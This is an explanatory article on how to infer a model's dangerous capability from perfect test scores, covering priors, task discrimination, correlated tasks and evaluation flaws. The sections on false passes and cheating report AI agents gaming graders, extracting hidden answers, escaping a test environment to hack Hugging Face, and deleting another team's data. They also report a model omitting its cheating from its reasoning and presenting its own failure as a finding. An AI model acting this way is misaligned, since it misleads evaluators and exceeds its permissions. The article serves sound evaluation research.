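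The previous model's level is another natural starting point for the prior. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways to estimate the ability of models that had solved every available question. Its best baseline using scores alone was the average ability of models from the preceding half-year, which doesn't account for any improvement since then. The study also tried AI judges that compared models' working, and those calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. A prior based on the last generation is most likely to fail when developers change how they train models, which is also when a leap over a threshold is most plausible. Evaluators can extend the previous level along the trend of earlier models, but this has its own problems.

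Some researchers base the prior on the test itself. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the logarithm of each capability a normal prior with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, chosen to spread probability over the range that its tests cover. This is sensible when the agents' abilities probably fall within that range, but much less so when the ladder stops short of the threshold. In the running example, a prior centred on the middle rung, at 4 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 doublings would put the probability that the model exceeds the threshold at 2%, rising to only 14% after full marks. If the evaluator had used an easier test, the prior would have been centred lower still, even though the choice of test is no reason to think the model safer.

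That leaves expert judgment, which evaluators use whether or not they write it down. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR said it did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, because its tests had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. METR was using an informal prior to doubt a value that its tests couldn't exclude. The prior was probably reasonable, but a reader can't tell how strong it was.

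A written prior is easier to examine. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends recording experts' views as probability distributions, which show a range of plausible values and avoid the false precision of a single score. Even experts with good access to the evidence may have to report a wide range. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check how METR had weighed it.

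### The objection that priors are arbitrary

None of these sources fixes a unique prior, so a critic may conclude that a posterior of 22% is just the evaluator's opinion, despite the calculation. Philosophers have long argued about this problem. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, and some would assign every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason not to.

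Even a uniform prior can give different answers, depending on the scale and range over which it is uniform. If the evaluator treats every doubling from 1 hour to 1,024 hours as equally likely, full marks on a test with a hard ceiling put the probability of having crossed the threshold at 67%. If every hour in that range is equally likely, the probability is 95%. Keeping equal doublings but extending the range to 16,384 hours gives 80%. The test provides no basis for choosing among these priors.

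The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, even when the prior is left unstated. Anyone who concludes from full marks that a model is probably dangerous, or probably safe, has assumed something about the abilities above the ceiling. Stating the prior lets others dispute that assumption. Evaluators can also show how the answer varies over a set of priors by updating each one and reporting the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) surveys this approach.

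The set of priors is hard to choose. If it includes every way of distributing belief above 16 hours, the posterior in the running example can be anything from 0% to 100%. That range accurately reflects what a hard ceiling alone establishes about the threshold, but it is useless for a decision. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that a set this large may include unrealistic priors, such as one that treats an extreme scenario as certain. They propose keeping only the priors close to a benchmark.

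An older method is to "contaminate" a starting prior. The evaluator might give that prior 90% of the weight and let the other 10% go anywhere. With the prior that has a best guess of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the probability that a model with full marks has crossed the threshold is lowest, at 16%, when the free weight is all between 16 and 64 hours. It is highest, at 42%, when the free weight is all above 64 hours. If the developer would strengthen its safeguards at any probability over 10%, the remaining disagreement about the prior doesn't change what it should do.

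The four normal priors in the earlier table give a wider range, from 0.9% to 45%, and only the narrowest gives a probability below 10%. A developer that wanted to avoid new safeguards would have to defend that prior. It would have to claim 95% confidence, before any testing, that the horizon lies between about 2 and 32 hours, a span of 3.9 doublings. That is almost as precise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 after testing, which had an interval of 3.5 doublings.

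## How well the test separates models near the threshold

On a real test, the chance of full marks rises gradually around the threshold, so the Bayes factor depends on how much more often models above the threshold get full marks than models a little below it.

### Information

On the logistic curve, the chance of passing a task, p, changes with ability at a rate of a × p × (1 − p), where a is the discrimination, or slope. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of p × (1 − p). Statisticians square the first quantity and divide by the second to get the task's information, which measures how precisely the result locates ability:

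information = a² × p × (1 − p)

A task gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of passing it, because the outcome is hardest to predict. With a slope of 1, a task gives 0.25 units of information about a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty, 0.105 about a model two doublings above that, and 0.018 about a model four doublings above.

| Slope | Information from a 16-hour task about a model with a 16-hour horizon | With a 64-hour horizon (the threshold) | With a 256-hour horizon |
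|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.022 | 0.00006 |

A steeper slope makes a task more informative about models close to its difficulty and much less informative about those far from it. Information from independent tasks adds up, so the formula also gives the number of easy tasks needed to match a hard one. For a model at the threshold, one 64-hour task provides as much information as 2.4 tasks of 16 hours if the slope is 1, and as much as about 100 if the slope is 3.

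### The running example with a soft ceiling

This example uses a slope of 1 and the prior with a best guess of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 2 doublings. It again treats the five top-rung tasks as independent, so a model exactly at the threshold gets full marks on them 53% of the time.

To find the posterior, the evaluator multiplies the prior density at each ability by the chance of five passes at that ability. Integrating the products numerically gives the following.

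| Model's horizon | Prior probability | Average chance of full marks | Probability of both | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 hours | 69.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 to 64 hours | 24.2% | 19% | 4.7% | 48% |
| 64 hours or more | 6.7% | 73% | 4.8% | 50% |

Full marks raise the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 6.7% to about 50% (a Bayes factor of about 14), compared with 22% under the hard ceiling (a Bayes factor of 3.9). Under the hard ceiling, every model between 16 and 64 hours got full marks, but here four in five of them fail at least one task. Models above the threshold also fail tasks, but much less often.

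This calculation leaves out the ten easier tasks and assumes every pass is genuine. It also relies on the logistic curve to estimate how often models with horizons of 30 or 40 hours fail a 16-hour task. If they fail less often than the curve predicts, 50% is too high.

### Why a sharper test can give a lower probability

In the running example, raising the slope above 1 makes the test sharper but makes full marks weaker evidence of danger.

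| Slope | Horizon at which full marks are an even bet | Chance of full marks before the test | Bayes factor | Above the threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225 hours | 5% | 13 | 48% |
| 1 | 60 hours | 10% | 14 | 50% |
| 2 | 31 hours | 17% | 9 | 39% |
| 3 | 25 hours | 20% | 7 | 33% |
| Hard ceiling | 16 hours | 31% | 4 | 22% |

A model with a 32-hour horizon, half the threshold, gets full marks 21% of the time at a slope of 1 and 78% of the time at a slope of 3. Full marks at the steeper slope are better evidence that a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, and the evaluator can then be 99.7% sure that it does. But the steeper slope does little to separate horizons between 16 and 64 hours from those above 64, and the prior makes the lower range 3.6 times as likely.

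With a shallower curve, five passes in a row are much harder to achieve than a single pass. At a slope of 1, a model needs a horizon of about 60 hours to have an even chance of five passes. This is almost exactly the threshold, which is why the posterior is so high. At lower slopes, five passes are even harder to achieve, but they separate strong models from weak ones less clearly. At a slope of zero, every model would have the same chance of full marks, so the result would provide no evidence of capability.

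Slopes on real tasks seem to be shallower than 1. In the standard fit from METR's (2026) analysis of modelling choices, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks of about 70 minutes. Its log odds of passing fall by 1.39 over those 3.4 doublings of task length, which implies a slope of about 0.4. When METR gave all models a common slope, the fit implied a slope of about 0.6 and predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve METR tried. Both slopes average over tasks of the same length but different difficulty, so the curve for any one task is probably steeper.

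The same analysis showed that better performance can lower the estimate. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A long horizon estimated from such a curve may therefore partly reflect carelessness on short tasks.

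### Where to put the top rung

The sharper test gives a lower probability only because its hardest tasks are below the threshold. The next table keeps the slope at 1 and the prior the same, but changes the difficulty of the five hardest tasks.

| Length of top-rung tasks | Full marks among models above the threshold | Full marks among models below it | Above the threshold, after full marks | Above the threshold, after anything less |
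|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (below the threshold) | 73% | 5.2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 64 hours (at the threshold) | 21% | 0.09% | 94% | 5.4% |
| 256 hours (above the threshold) | 1.6% | under 0.0001% | over 99.9% | 6.6% |

Full marks on 64-hour tasks would nearly establish that a model is above the threshold, but only about one in five models above it would get them. Most such models are only a little above the threshold and have an even or slightly better chance on each task. Full marks on 256-hour tasks would be almost conclusive, but hardly any model would get them, and anything less would leave the probability that a model is above the threshold almost unchanged, at 6.6%. The 16-hour tasks are the best of the three for ruling out that a model is above the threshold, since a model that fails even one has only a 2% chance of being above it.

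A steeper slope helps when the rung is at the threshold. If the slope is 3 and the tasks take 64 hours, full marks raise the probability that a model is above the threshold to 99%, and 53% of the models above the threshold get full marks. An evaluator who can write only a few hard, clean tasks should therefore set their difficulty at the threshold. On such a rung, the evaluator should also record the number of passes rather than only whether the model got full marks, because four out of five is strong evidence too.

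Tasks above a model's ability also stop the estimate from drifting upwards. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks in the suite, and there were few long tasks. The paper therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them, which is plausible when it can't write out its reasoning. This cut the estimated horizon from 150 minutes to about 19. The size of the drop shows that the real tasks had done little to limit how high the estimate could go.

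### Five tasks or one

The 50% posterior assumes that the top-rung tasks are independent, meaning that once the model's ability is known, passing one gives no more information about the others. If all five instead need the same trick, and any model that can do it passes them all, five passes are only as much evidence as one. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then pass all five half the time instead of 3% of the time, and the posterior would drop to about 18%.

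Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. If results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, modeled the way Nguyen and Fithian model repeated runs of a single task, the posterior is 27%. Dependence matters even more on a shallower curve. At a slope of 0.5, the posterior is 48% if the five tasks are independent and 13% if they behave as one.

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model evidently has strengths and gaps that task length doesn't capture. It will tend to pass or fail tasks together when they draw on the same strength.

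Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the goal is usually to make something run faster or score higher. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had pass rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of these problems. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation tasks in general. The four large gains could be separate signs of higher ability, but improvement at optimisation alone would explain them equally well.

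Results from earlier models can help estimate how much the tasks depend on each other. If models of similar overall ability tend to pass all the top-rung tasks or none of them, the five tasks provide closer to one independent task's worth of evidence than five. Variety among tasks matters in large tests too. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. With less variety, the test could miss the kind of task the model fails.

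### The thin top of METR's suite

METR's suite is a real example of a test with few tasks at its hardest level. In May 2026, it had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, and none longer than 30 hours. In a comment that The Decoder quoted, METR described measurements in that range as "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage".

Adding long tasks had already reduced the uncertainty once. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it raised the number of tasks at least 8 hours long from 14 to 31. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

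Much of that gain disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range. The estimate was later corrected to 12 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the corrected estimate by 40%, to a little over 7 hours, mainly because of the five RE-Bench problems.

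The length of the hardest tasks is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It calculated that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It also warned that the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. If the five 16-hour tasks in the running example would really take an expert 4 hours each, a model with full marks would have a 19% probability of having crossed the threshold, instead of 50%. If they would take 64 hours each, the probability would be 94%.

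An error of that size on all five tasks at once is unlikely, but errors may not cancel out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The likely direction of the error is unclear. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so inflated task lengths probably don't account for most of the measured ability.

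Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, the distance to the threshold would be uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI models. The same could be true of tasks longer than any available. If difficulty does not rise at all between 16 and 64 hours, full marks raise the probability that the model meets the threshold from 31% to 98%. If difficulty instead rises twice as fast over that range, full marks raise the probability from 0.6% to only 6%.

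Longer tasks would show which of these is right, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and doubted that many experienced programmers would agree to do it. METR extended its suite in November 2026 with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The counts above describe the suite before that change. The full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

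### Judging the test by weaker models

The cap on the Bayes factor depends on how often models below the threshold get full marks, and the running example takes that rate from an assumed curve. An evaluator might instead measure it by giving the test to models clearly below the threshold and counting perfect scores.

The models that are clearly below the threshold are mostly far below it. In the running example, an evaluator might be confident that a model is below the threshold only if its horizon is under 16 hours, because those models do visibly badly on the test. They get full marks 0.3% of the time, but the rate for all models below the threshold is 5.2%. Models with horizons between 16 and 64 hours account for 96% of the perfect scores below the threshold. Using 0.3% instead of 5.2% would raise the Bayes factor from 14 to about 250 and the posterior from 50% to 95%.

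Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test can look accurate on clear-cut cases and do much worse on the doubtful ones, where doctors need it. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary infections in 366 adults. Before seeing the result, doctors recorded how likely they thought an infection was. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients they rated above 50%, most of whom had typical symptoms, but 56% among the other 259. The dipstick's errors were missed infections, whereas the evaluator's are false alarms, but either way, checking a test only on easy cases makes it look better than it is.

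The way evaluators write tasks makes the bias worse. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. The models available when METR wrote the hardest tasks were therefore bound to do badly on them. Their failures partly reflect how METR chose the tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a later model still below the threshold would pass.

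Testing only a few models below the threshold also limits the inference. If none of twenty such models gets full marks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of full marks among them is 14%, so full marks support a Bayes factor of no more than about 7. This bound assumes that the twenty models are independent and typical of models below the threshold. Several versions from one developer, trained in similar ways, would provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

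Models just below the threshold are the most useful for this purpose. Identifying one takes a better and usually more expensive test, such as a trial in which the model attempts a project of several weeks. Such trials are too expensive to run on every new release, but a few would show how often near-threshold models get full marks on the cheaper test. Without them, the evaluator can fit a curve to the weaker models' results and use it to predict the rate closer to the threshold. That prediction is sensitive to the curve's slope. In the running example, models between 16 and 64 hours get full marks 19% of the time if the slope is 1, and 57% of the time if it is 3.

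## When full marks misstate the capability in question

So far, every pass in the running example has been genuine, every task has been solvable, and the threshold has been on the same scale as the test. In real tests, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold, which changes what a perfect record means.

### False passes

A model gets a false pass when it passes a task without using the skill the task is meant to measure. The model may have cheated or known a leaked answer, or the grader may have accepted bad work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its agent tests and found several cases of leaked solutions and of models gaming the grader.

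Let p be the model's honest pass rate, and c the share of its would-be failures that turn into undetected false passes. Then:

apparent pass rate = p + c × (1 − p)

A model below the threshold that legitimately passes 30% of top-rung tasks has a 0.3^5, or 0.24%, chance of passing five out of five. If every model below the threshold were like this one, full marks could multiply the odds of danger by up to about 410. Suppose the model also gets an undetected false pass on 30% of the tasks it would have failed. Its apparent pass rate less than doubles, to 51%, but its chance of full marks rises 14-fold, to 3.5%, so the largest possible Bayes factor drops to 29.

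The lower bound on the pass rate also falls. Five passes out of five give a 95% lower bound of 55% on the apparent rate. If c is 30%, the lower bound on the honest rate is 36%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 11 hours on the logistic curve instead of 18.

In the running example, the damage depends on where the top rung is. The next table uses the same prior as before (a best guess of 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 doublings) and the same slope of 1, and gives every model the same c.

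| Would-be failures that become false passes | Above the threshold, after full marks on 16-hour tasks | Above the threshold, after full marks on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 46% | 89% |
| 30% | 37% | 68% |

False passes weaken the evidence from full marks more when the test is harder. Many models just below the threshold legitimately get full marks on the 16-hour tasks, so a few false perfect scores make little difference. Models below the threshold so rarely earn full marks on the 64-hour tasks that false perfect scores soon outnumber legitimate ones. An evaluator who writes harder tasks to make full marks more convincing therefore also has to check more strictly for false passes.

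The table also assumes that each false pass happens independently. But a flaw in the grading software may let a model pass every task on the rung. If there is a 10% chance that a model has an unnoticed exploit of this kind, full marks on the 64-hour tasks leave only a 17% probability that it is above the threshold, down from 94%. For the 16-hour tasks, the probability falls from 50% to 27%. Because one flaw can produce all five passes, adding more tasks with the same grader won't help.

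### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

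Rates for eight of the twenty models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
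| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These percentages aren't values of c, because Gray Swan counts only the cheating it caught, on tasks that weren't capability tests, and divides by all runs rather than just those that would otherwise have failed. Still, the spread suggests that the same perfect record should carry different weight for different models. If c equaled these rates, the cap for a model with an honest pass rate of 30% would be about 375 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and 4.5 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

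Real capability tests show a narrower range. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that attempt rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often. This somewhat supports using one value of c on both sides of the threshold, though a stronger model may well succeed more often when it tries.

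Cheating may be more common on hard tasks, where an honest solution is difficult to find. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR report, gives cheating as the source of at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If half of all runs on such tasks appeared to succeed, and the cheats would otherwise have failed, c would be about 14% before any screening. Screening would have to go badly wrong to leave a c of 30%, as in the example with a 51% apparent pass rate, where about 41% of the passes are false.

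### Screening for cheats

METR runs each task six times. According to its time-horizon page, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change their scores. By default, METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure.

This choice can determine the entire result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

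| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | over 270 hours | – |

The running example's threshold of 64 hours falls between the first two estimates. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheats as passes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may deny it credit for tasks it could have done honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. It would be cleaner to close the loophole and run the task again.

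Screening can be worth doing even if it misses some cheating. If the model in the earlier example gets false passes on 30% of its would-be failures and reviewers catch nine in ten of them, c falls to 3% and the cap rises from 29 to about 290. But the catch rate is hard to know. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and believes that none of them include successful cheating, but it can only rule out cheating it knows how to find. Asking the model is no substitute for review, because in AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

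On hacking tests, cheating can itself be evidence of danger. InternetUA recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An evaluator who only marked those runs as failures would have discarded the test's most alarming result. The score should exclude the false pass, and the evaluator should count the break-in separately as evidence of hacking ability.

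### Ceilings below 100%

Broken tasks distort scores in the other direction. If a task's answer key is wrong or a required file is missing, no model can pass it legitimately. The highest legitimate score is then below 100%, and a model that reaches it has hit the ceiling without getting full marks.

Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, audited a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They checked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording or more than one correct option. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. A model with perfect knowledge of virology could have lost a large share of the marks and appeared not to know the subject.

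An error rate that would be minor on a long test is a serious problem on a rung with few tasks. If each of five top-rung tasks has a 6.5% chance of being broken, there is a 29% chance that at least one is, in which case no model could honestly get full marks.

Suppose the model in the running example passes four of the five 16-hour tasks. If all five tasks are sound, the probability that the model is above the threshold is about 15%. If the failed task turns out to be impossible, the evaluator should drop it and treat the record as four out of four. The probability then rises to 44%, because the model's only failure no longer counts as evidence of a limit to its ability.

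A plateau is a reason to look for a hidden ceiling, especially if strong models from different developers stop at about the same score and fail the same tasks on every run while passing others that should be harder. If several models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is the first thing to check. These patterns don't prove that a task is broken, because models trained in similar ways can share a real weakness. To find out, an expert has to solve the task using only what the model was given and submit the solution to the grader.

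Evaluators do find such tasks. METR says some of its tasks need fixing partway through an evaluation, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the January 2026 update of its suite removed flawed tasks. AISI accidentally ran a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

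Auditors who check only the failed tasks will find the broken tasks that lowered scores but miss the lenient graders that raised them, so every correction will make the model look stronger. They should check a sample of the passes just as carefully. Any pass on a task they know to be impossible deserves particular attention, because the model must have cheated, seen the faulty key or guessed. A perfect score on a test with known errors is therefore more suspicious than a score just short of perfect.

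### The gap between the test and the threshold

Even when a test is sound and a model passes it legitimately, the test measures only a proxy for the dangerous ability. How much a pass should change our estimate of that ability therefore also depends on how closely the proxy is related to it.

With a hard ceiling at 16 hours, full marks raise the expected ability on the tested scale by 2.3 doublings, from 3 to 5.3. Suppose that the evaluator has the same prior for the dangerous ability, with the same spread, and that the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. If they also follow a joint normal distribution, the expected change carries over in proportion:

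rise in dangerous ability = correlation × rise in tested ability

The expected dangerous ability therefore rises by half as much, a little over one doubling. The probability that it exceeds the threshold increases from 6.7% to 15%, compared with 22% if the test had measured the dangerous ability directly. If the correlation were zero, full marks would leave the probability at 6.7%.

An evaluator can easily assume too high a correlation between performance on the test and performance at the dangerous activity. Across all the models of the past several years, almost any two skills rise together, because newer models are better at nearly everything. But the evaluator already knows that the model being tested is new, so the relevant correlation is the one among models they would have expected to be about equally capable. That correlation can be much lower.

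There is also reason to expect full marks to overstate ability on work that is hard to check automatically. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and test designers prefer such tasks because they are easy to grade, so training and testing concentrate on the same kind of work. In a progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

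### Tests of real work and judgment

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on its own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In an earlier round, in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded each piece of work against a list of what a human employee would have to get right. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back.

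The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

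No model met the standard, but Epoch had already removed one task, basic chart-making, from the October set when Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A test that drops tasks once models master them will tend to show failure however fast models improve, so the detailed faults are better evidence of a gap than the overall result.

METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

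These weaknesses are shrinking, however. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. OpenAI reported a similar gap that month between tasks its employees assign and the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret it.

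For a threshold on automating AI research, this is fairly good evidence that the correlation is well below 1. But six models and a handful of task types are too few to estimate its value, and the graders at both organisations were judging work close to their own, where their standards may be unusually high.

### How narrow tests can understate danger

Better prompting cannot improve a model's results on tasks it has already passed. But a critic can reply that the evidence for a gap comes from the model's failures on other tasks, and those failures may reflect poor instructions, missing tools or too small a budget.

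METR tunes its setup before each evaluation. It tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks, picks the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes whatever causes spurious failures. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Tuning the setup is harder for open-ended work, because there is no quick score to tune against.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from it. Still, the increase shows that a low score on realistic work can go out of date quickly.

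The effect of poor prompting on the inference can be calculated much like that of false passes. Suppose a judgment test is well run, so that 10% of models above the threshold fail it and 90% of models below it do. A failure then lowers a 15% probability of danger to about 2%. If poor prompting spoils half of the attempts that would have succeeded, failure rates rise to 55% above the threshold and 95% below it, and a failure lowers the probability only to about 9%. A developer that relies on such a failure to discount full marks should therefore show how hard it tried to get a pass.

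How much weak judgment matters also depends on the threshold. A model that can't choose a sensible experiment is some way from running a research programme alone. But a person using a model to build a weapon may be able to supply the judgment and correct the mistakes, much as Epoch's staff would have to do with work that scores 65%. The test may measure the narrow technical skill that the person lacks, so the evaluator has less reason to discount full marks for thresholds of that kind.

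## What the rest of the test adds

When a model gets full marks, the evaluator also has its results on the easier tasks, its repeated attempts at each task and a written record of how it worked. Some tasks give a score instead of a pass or fail. All of this can help show how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest task.

### Failures on the easier rungs

A pass rate that declines towards the top of the ladder suggests that the model's limit is close, while a rate that stays at 100% does not show how far away it is. In the running example, the ten passes on the lower rungs add little to the evidence from the five at the top. With a slope of 1 and the prior centred on 8 hours, the ten passes raise the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 50% to 55%.

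Failures matter much more. If the model passes all ten easier tasks but only three of the five hardest, the probability is 4%.

When the logistic curve has the same slope for every task, the ability estimate depends only on how many tasks the model passes, so failing a one-hour task counts as much as failing a 16-hour one. That is hard to accept for AI models, which sometimes fail trivial tasks. One of the alternative curves in METR's March 2026 analysis allows for such failures by multiplying every predicted chance of success by 0.995. The next table applies the same correction to the running example.

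| Tasks passed (bottom, middle, top) | Above the threshold, with no slips | Above the threshold, if 0.5% of would-be passes fail by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 55% | 55% |
| 4, 5, 5 | 19% | 41% |
| 5, 4, 5 | 19% | 25% |
| 5, 5, 4 | 19% | 20% |
| 5, 5, 3 | 4% | 4% |

If a model can fail by accident, how much a failure counts depends on the length of the task. A model strong enough to pass five 16-hour tasks would almost never fail a one-hour task for lack of ability, so such a failure is likely to be a slip. A failure on a 16-hour task still counts nearly in full. The slip rate is a guess that METR based loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks, and doubling it to 1% would raise the 41% to 46%.

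Repeated attempts can also reveal a decline that doesn't show up in whole-task scores. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each task, and the evaluator counts a task as passed if at least three succeed. The model could succeed on all 20 attempts at the bottom rung, 19 at the middle and 16 at the top, and still get full marks. Fitting the logistic curve to the separate attempts gives a horizon of about 40 hours. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so this estimate is less precise than one from sixty independent results, but it is finite.

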